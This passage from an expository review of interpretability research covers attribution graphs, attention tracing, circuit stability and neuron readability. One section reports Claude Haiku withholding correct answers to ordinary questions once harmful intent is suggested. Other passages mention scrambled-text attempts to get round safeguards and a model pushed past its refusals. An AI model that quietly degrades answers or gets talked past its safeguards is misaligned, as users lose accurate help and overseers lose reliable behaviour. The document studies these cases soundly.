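These figures come from the 18-layer research model and are weak evidence about Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error. They also measure a share of the influence within a graph, which is narrower than a share of the model's computation. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it could have a perfect score and still leave out why the model attended to one word rather than another.

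Pruning makes a graph easier to read but lowers its scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an invented acronym, a graph pruned to keep 95% of the influence had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting gave 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting gave 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

### Whether the substitute works like the original

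An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the same outputs as the model by the same steps. A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data through different steps, and then give wrong outputs on unfamiliar text.

To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted from the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was entirely correct. That is a good result, but the design of such experiments nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match the graph. They mainly test whether the effects carry on correctly from the second feature to a third and on to the output.

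A stricter test compared the effects of making the same small change in the original model and in its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1). The discrepancies then grew significantly from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. The substitute therefore reproduces least reliably the multi-step chains that make the graphs interesting. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they imitated the MLP outputs better.

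In the Copenhagen example, the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph leaves out this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but less faithful.

Outside groups have reproduced many of the findings on smaller open models and met similar problems. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that cross-layer transcoders recovered interesting structure, but also found hints that they may break a computation into different parts than other methods do. A review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with contributors from several laboratories, gives an example from arithmetic. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models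 represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show features for particular combinations of digits, but no helix. The review attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry.

### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues published prompts on which their method failed. The most basic failures occur because the method holds attention fixed. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model attended to that word. Earlier work on induction heads had explained this step in much smaller models, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their graph could count as a regression.

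The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the label of option B, but it didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct or how that determined where it attended.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues filled part of this gap with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head compares query and key vectors, which both depend on the residual stream. The researchers could write the residual stream as a sum of features, so they split the head's attention score for a position into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

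On the prompt about Aunt Sally, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for such names from the key side of selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

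On the multiple-choice question, some attention heads attended to text where a "correct answer" feature was active. Moving this feature to another option could change Haiku's choice. This traces the computation one step further back than the original graph did, but it does not show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders, with features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt under study. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head didn't attend to other positions.

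### Correct answers withheld under harmful framing

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used attention tracing to study a behaviour across a set of prompts. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

Haiku still seemed to represent the right answer. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature remained more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that select an answer attended less to the right option, because a feature associated with refusing a request and offering something safer interacted with features that detect harmful phrases. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers worked equally well, which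 is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The explanation is incomplete. If harm detection on the correct option causes the problem, suppressing the harm-detection feature there should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. Parts of the activations that no feature accounted for also interacted with the refusal feature. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

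The researchers also don't know where the mechanism came from. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful framing. Later training may have created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

Both attention studies label heads by what they do on a few kinds of prompt, but the same head may behave differently on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for investigating individual heads more broadly.

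### Error nodes, suppressed features and split features

Error nodes can hide a whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in misspelled words with scrambled capitals, to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, and Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder was trained on more ordinary text and probably imitated the model poorly on this prompt. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so this weakness affects cases that safety researchers particularly want to understand.

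A standard graph shows only active features, so it also misses features whose inactivity matters. By default, Haiku activates features meaning that it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan should therefore include the "can't answer" features that stayed off. The researchers found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works if someone already suspects which comparison will be revealing, but a transcoder has tens of millions of other inactive features that might matter.

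Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts. A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation, but features became narrower as the transcoder grew. The same mechanism can then appear as different features on two prompts, and researchers may not notice that it is the same.

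Supernodes partly solve this problem, but they require manual work and lose some detail. Feature labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check a feature on every pair of numbers up to 99, and they found that they had mislabeled some features when they relied on sample texts. One feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but they had thought it responded to any sum that ends in 5.

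### From one prompt to a general algorithm

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Part of each connection between features is the same for every prompt, so the weights between features could in principle supply the general account, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games.

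Giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together made the list easier to understand, but it risks hiding inhibition, since a feature will seldom be active at the same time as one it reliably switches off. The researchers had more success when they looked only at features active on two-digit addition, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed into features for answers that end in 5. Addition is unusually convenient because researchers can test every input in the range. Ameisen and colleagues described the ideal as interpretable units joined by connections that hold for every input, and said their own graphs fell short of it.

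### How often the method gave a satisfying answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said this share was hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. The cases they published are successes, and they wrote that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one of the best-known cases, Haiku writes a rhyming poem and activates features for a possible final word of a line before it starts that line. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

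This ambiguity limits the method's use for safety. Finding a deceptive step in a graph would be useful evidence, but the graph could miss a step that lay in an error node, an attention pattern or a suppressed feature. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method was very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem would justify only a very modest increase in confidence.

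### Thousands of tokens, one graph at a time

Each graph explains the choice of one token. Lindsey and colleagues reported that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. At one to two hours per graph, reading a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and an AI agent's answer may be several thousand tokens long. Many tokens are routine and need no graph, but someone first has to decide which tokens do.

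Longer prompts also produce larger graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. They noted that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. The table of possible connections grows with the square of that number, so making a prompt ten times as long makes the table about a hundred times as large. Users can limit how many nodes the software traces, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

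Some researchers have tried to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs, which saves labour but can't recover computation that the graphs leave out. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a procedure that typically selects 200 to 700 features from an initial 600 to 5,000 and groups them into supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to summarise what each group responds to and what it promotes. Its main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and one of its tasks was again to name the capital of the state that contains a given city.

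Another approach is to build graphs for only part of a long chain of reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence, to find written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) replaces the human reader with a classifier that looks for reasoning mistakes using graph statistics such as the number of features, the density of connections and the influence of error nodes. The classifier could flag a suspicious step in a long answer, but a person would still have to work out what went wrong.

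In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) analyzed conversations by turn (one whole message from the user or the assistant) instead of by token. They averaged a model's activations over each turn and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. They calculated that a graph of a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for a graph of individual tokens.

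The researchers tried this on a real 14-turn conversation in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first refused a request, later complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300. The researchers traced the graph back by hand from the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With features trained on single tokens, tracing back led to features for chemical names and the data format JSON, which made no sense as an explanation.

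Averaging discards detail, however. Another model matched a list of features to the correct one of ten texts 74% of the time with averaged features and up to 95% of the time with token-level features. Der and colleagues also changed features in 300 conversations and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were less accurate with averaged features than with token-level ones. Accuracy fell with both as conversations grew from two turns to six, so shrinking the graph did not remove the errors that come with longer conversations.

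*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model's written reasoning rather than its internal features. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the reasoning into units such as steps, leaves out one unit at a time and estimates how the probability of each later unit depends on the earlier ones. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of alternative methods. They can identify an early step that affects the final answer, but they don't explain how the network gets from that step to the answer.

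## Six tasks in five open models: whether a circuit belongs to its task

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, but a circuit for a whole task has to hold across many prompts and should differ from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani call these two properties consistency and specificity. The usual tests of necessity and sufficiency measure neither. For example, removing a model's first layer would ruin its arithmetic, but that would not make the layer an arithmetic circuit, because removing it would ruin the model's grammar too.

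They measured both properties in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, plus Qwen3. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying the indirect object of a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy school science questions from the ARC benchmark, and answering hard ones from the same benchmark.

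### How the study defined a task's circuit

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every part of the model for importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), of which each model has between 234 and 1,188, and once with single MLP neurons, of which each has between about 229,000 and 350,000.

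They also used two scoring methods, both refinements of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, since a single gradient can miss an important part. RelP (relevance patching) takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt but changes the rules of the backward pass to approximate real patching more closely. For example, it treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants.

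Consistency is measured by reuse, the share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. The other two measures come from removing circuits and testing the model on 200 new prompts:

*necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy*

*specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit*

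The random parts match the circuit in number and type. If a model scores 100% intact, 90% without the random parts and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. A specificity gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers the model's score on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

### Consistent components and specific neurons

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
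|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but they are barely specific to their tasks. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than other tasks, but on a typical prompt only about 4% of the important neurons are in the task's circuit.

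The two Gemma models make the result for components look more surprising than it is. The base model has 234 components, so the top 10% contains 24 of them, and under EAP-IG almost all of these were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. Every task's circuit therefore consisted mostly of the same MLP blocks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. No removal test could have found much specificity in these circuits. But the specificity gaps under EAP-IG were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points in the Llama and Qwen models, even though their circuits contained more attention heads and differed more between tasks.

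RelP's average gap comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Removing RelP's component circuits also did only slightly more damage than removing random parts, so they are weak candidates for the mechanism of any task.

Some tasks were also exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change the models' accuracy on that task. On Boolean logic, necessity was low for both components and neurons, although the component circuits recurred reliably. Parts can therefore recur across prompts without being important to the answer.

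### Two methods that find different circuits

Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts two circuits share by the number of parts that appear in either. Two 24-part circuits that share nine parts score 9/39, or 0.23. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, equivalent to sharing about 17 of 24 parts.

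Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If a circuit is a real structure inside the model, it should depend on the model and the behaviour, and reliable methods should roughly agree on its parts. Because the methods disagree, it is unclear whether "the circuit for addition" is a structure in the model or a product of the scoring method.

Removing EAP-IG's component circuits did far more damage, relative to removing random parts, than removing the other method's, which could suggest that EAP-IG is the better method. For neurons, however, the two methods' circuits were about equally necessary and specific but overlapped by only 0.16, so the standard tests give no reason to prefer either.

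Both methods could also be right about different things. RelP takes its gradient at the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages over a path between the two prompts, so they may favour parts that play different roles. The overlap is also well above chance, since two random selections of a tenth of the parts would score about 0.05. Even so, a researcher who publishes a diagram from only one method cannot tell which of its parts another method would have left out.

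### The indirect-object circuit at the end of training

Li and Subramani also applied EAP-IG to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight checkpoints came from the main stage of training. The other two came from alternative versions of a short final stage, each of which used about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate.

Component circuits were most consistent early in training. Under a stricter definition, which required a component to appear on 95% of prompts, reuse was 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens.

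The circuit for indirect objects changed most at the end of training. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, its necessity was between 50% and 70%. After the final stage, which used about 1% as much text as the main one, its necessity fell to between 9% and 13%. These figures are for larger circuits, drawn from the top 30% of components.

The drop in necessity does not show that the model abandoned its old mechanism. Necessity is the damage from removing the circuit minus the damage from removing random components, so it falls if the first shrinks or the second grows. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani found that removing even a few at random can do a lot of damage. Still, the same procedure gave very different results before and after brief training, so an analysis of an intermediate checkpoint may be a poor guide to the released model.

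Other tasks are less informative about training because the model could barely do them until the final stage, when accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions.

### How circuits change with the choice of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average height calculated from a survey. They drew 100 samples from each set of prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each sample. Across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by an average of 0.56. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased.

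Approximation is only part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect for each prompt in the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When the effects were approximated with attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to effects that already varied between prompts.

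The circuit found also depended on the settings. On a task about choosing a later year, one combination of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model gave a circuit that overlapped by only 0.086 with the most representative one, and both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The indirect-object results for the same model are less informative because every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and circuits that explain the model badly would be expected to differ from one another.

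### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Better data would not help if several circuits explain a behaviour equally well. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the available evidence cannot single it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, also led by Méloux, that tested for this. The researchers trained multilayer perceptrons, small enough to search completely, to compute logical functions and listed every candidate explanation.

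Many explanations passed. A single network contained several circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods use different intermediate steps but give the same answer on all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. Tests of the intermediate steps rule out some candidates, but in these networks they still left more than one.

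Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both were 100% accurate. Removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. Each circuit was therefore sufficient and necessary by the usual standards.

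Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has no single privileged mechanism for the task. They argued that the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads found earlier in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers disable the main heads.

Their results also support the more modest conclusion that the circuits had a small common core, although most of the connections around it could be replaced. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 connections, and the real pair shared twice as many. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 such circuits, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate.

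To show that even the core was dispensable, the researchers reduced it to a chain of three connections that was 86.7% accurate on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Removing all three from previously found circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. A new search that excluded the three connections found no circuit more than 80% accurate on the whole task. The search succeeded once the researchers split the task by the order of the names, which suggests that the two orders can use different routes.

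The three-connection chain also shows how a circuit can pass a test without matching the model's normal computation. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. The original hand analysis of GPT-2 small classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head would attend equally to every position and lower the repeated name's logit twice. That would be enough to favour the right answer, but the head probably does not do this in the intact model.

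### Different circuits, one computation

The strongest reply to the evidence of instability is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. Given a random sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC, the automated search that deletes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found 75 circuits.

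The models appeared to copy rare and common tokens by a similar mechanism, although the circuits differed and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only with rare tokens helped about as broadly as the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared across most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between rare and common tokens without disrupting the task. They found a similar pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement.

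A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed differences in accuracy of around one or two percentage points, and they did not cover individual features inside a component.

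The study also found a flaw in a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection from a selected part even if the search chose only some of them. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

This kind of redundancy could explain some of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP. Li and Subramani compared the two methods' circuits by their overlap, which cannot show whether the circuits perform the same computation. Redundancy does not explain the low specificity of component circuits, because addition and science questions plainly require different computations.

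### Whether ablation is too crude

Setting a part's output to zero can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage might have little to do with the task. To check this, Li and Subramani repeated their experiments, replacing each output with its average over corrupted prompts. For component circuits, the accuracy losses under the two procedures correlated at 0.97. The specificity gaps rose only slightly, to 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

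Averaging does not solve the problem of redundant parts, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls overdetermination. Any method that compares a model with and without a part can miss a cause if another cause produces the same effect in its absence. Redundancy might explain why removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects did no harm. It is less likely to explain the component results under EAP-IG, where removing a circuit badly harmed every task.

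### Whether tasks should share parts

Li and Subramani suggest that overlap may reflect how models work rather than a failure of the method. Training may favour parts that serve many tasks, and MLP blocks plausibly do work that almost any later computation needs.

In the base Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attended to the tokens relevant to each task. It directed 47% of its attention to the names in indirect-object prompts, 47% to the logical values in Boolean prompts and 34% to the digits in addition prompts. A head that finds relevant tokens would be useful for almost any task.

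If shared parts were the whole explanation, setting them aside should leave parts that belong to one task. Li and Subramani tested this by comparing each pair of circuits and removing only the parts found in one of them. This worked well for addition, where removing the exclusive parts eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

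The overlap also weakens an earlier argument. Researchers had found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But circuits for addition and science questions overlap too, so the shared components may only be ones that every task needs. For the same reason, editing a whole MLP block to change one behaviour is likely to affect others.

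### Whether the units or the tasks are too broad

One head or MLP block can hold many overlapping features, so two tasks may use the same block for different purposes. Smaller units should then separate the tasks, and neurons did. Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and needed about a tenth as many units, 226 compared with 2,242. But average reuse across prompts was only 17% for features, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for components.

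The indirect-object task suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that were most important on each prompt made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from recurring features would therefore leave out the ones that select the name.

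The tasks may also be too broad. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that one named task can involve several mechanisms, and that averaging over prompts blends them into one circuit. Its method first clusters the prompts, then finds a circuit for each cluster. In one case, the circuit for problems with three operands also covered problems with two, but not vice versa.

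Components can be specific to a task when the task is defined more narrowly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) located the components involved in recalling one kind of fact in one question format. Copying their activations into a corrupted run restored 49% to 100% of performance on that combination. On other combinations the effect was between −10% and 17%, apart from one case of 45%. Because each set of components covered only one combination, accounting for a model's knowledge in this way would require a separate search for every combination.

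## Reading single neurons in very large models: the dispute of late 2026

Circuit researchers largely stopped using single neurons as units of analysis because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that named superposition. If his claim is right, researchers can study a large model's own neurons without first training a transcoder or sparse autoencoder to stand in for them.

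### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers calculated from the residual stream, and it can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream:

*neuron's contribution = activation × fixed output vector*

A negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs as separate "poles", which can have different functions.

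In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The team found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The two results are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria all differed, as DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, pointed out.

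The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its role look broader. Cammarata's tools also wrongly listed some of this neuron's responses as unrelated. In those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tools missed because they used only the preceding text. Cammarata offered the percentage as a rough guide and warned against reading much into its exact value.

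A flexible enough description could make almost any set of responses look like one job, so it matters whether descriptions predict new responses. DeepTech深科技 described a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. An AI agent used each description to write texts that should activate the neuron and texts of similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that could be assessed, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. Including similar texts makes the test fairly demanding, because a description that is too broad will fail. The test cannot detect a job that the description left out.

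### New readings of the old vision examples

The best-known evidence against readable neurons was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a single shape that appears across everyday categories, a sharp V that opens outwards. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it.

*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. According to another Chinese account of the essay, 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), Cammarata's team now describes these neurons as detectors of symmetrical objects that face the camera. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the older method of generating images to match a neuron kept producing dogs.

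If the network had stored its car feature across unrelated neurons, some later part should recover the feature from their combined activity. Cammarata found no part that did, and knew of no other published circuit of this kind. This finding removes the original example of superposition but doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata trained a similarly sized network with a more modern design on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car, many of which might share a single neuron in the smaller ones.

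In a more extreme experiment, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Broader detectors for continuous curves and closed loops replaced the detectors for curves at particular angles, even though superposition should become more useful when neurons are scarce. This is evidence against arbitrary mixing, but it is weaker if the layer mainly handled curves, because the layer would then have had few unrelated features to mix.

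### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training the way a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses might think they were unrelated.

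Under superposition, a network could group features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn very little from which features share a neuron. Under recursive generalization, each new response should be related to one the neuron already has. Researchers could test this by using checkpoints to see the order in which responses appear. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held everywhere they have looked.

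A plausible chain found after training is weaker evidence, because a few associations can connect almost any two concepts. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. A stricter test would predict the next concept a neuron will respond to before it does, or check whether real chains are shorter than chains between concepts picked at random. Even if the history is correct, a later part of the network that receives this neuron's signal still has to distinguish a flower from broccoli.

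### Ranking, describing and testing neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. This model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

The researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength on each token. When they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096, set the rest to zero and left the shared expert intact, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

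To work out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar patterns of connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a second, rare mode for tornadoes. With this method, what counts as a neuron's job depends less on a researcher's sense of which topics belong together, because two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way.

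The paper also includes random-direction baselines as a control. If random directions in the model had as few modes as neurons do, there would be little reason to treat neurons as special. Readable descriptions alone are not enough, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders often received similar interpretability scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights.

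AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token where it was strongly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
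- An agent wrote new texts, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is weaker evidence than the other two, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "ships" would distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random text even if the neuron responded to no other ship. The second and third results test whether a description predicts when the neuron is active and what would activate it more. None of the three establishes that every neuron has one meaning, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic.

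The texts used in such tests matter too. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked for tests on system prompts, nonsense, tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to get round safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail on the unanticipated behaviour that safety researchers care about most. Anthropic's attribution graphs had already failed on one such prompt, a request in misspelled words with scrambled capitals.

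### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Goodfire's work focuses on what activates a neuron and how the neuron interacts with others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, instead examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. It interprets the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which associates directions in a model's activations with words in its vocabulary.

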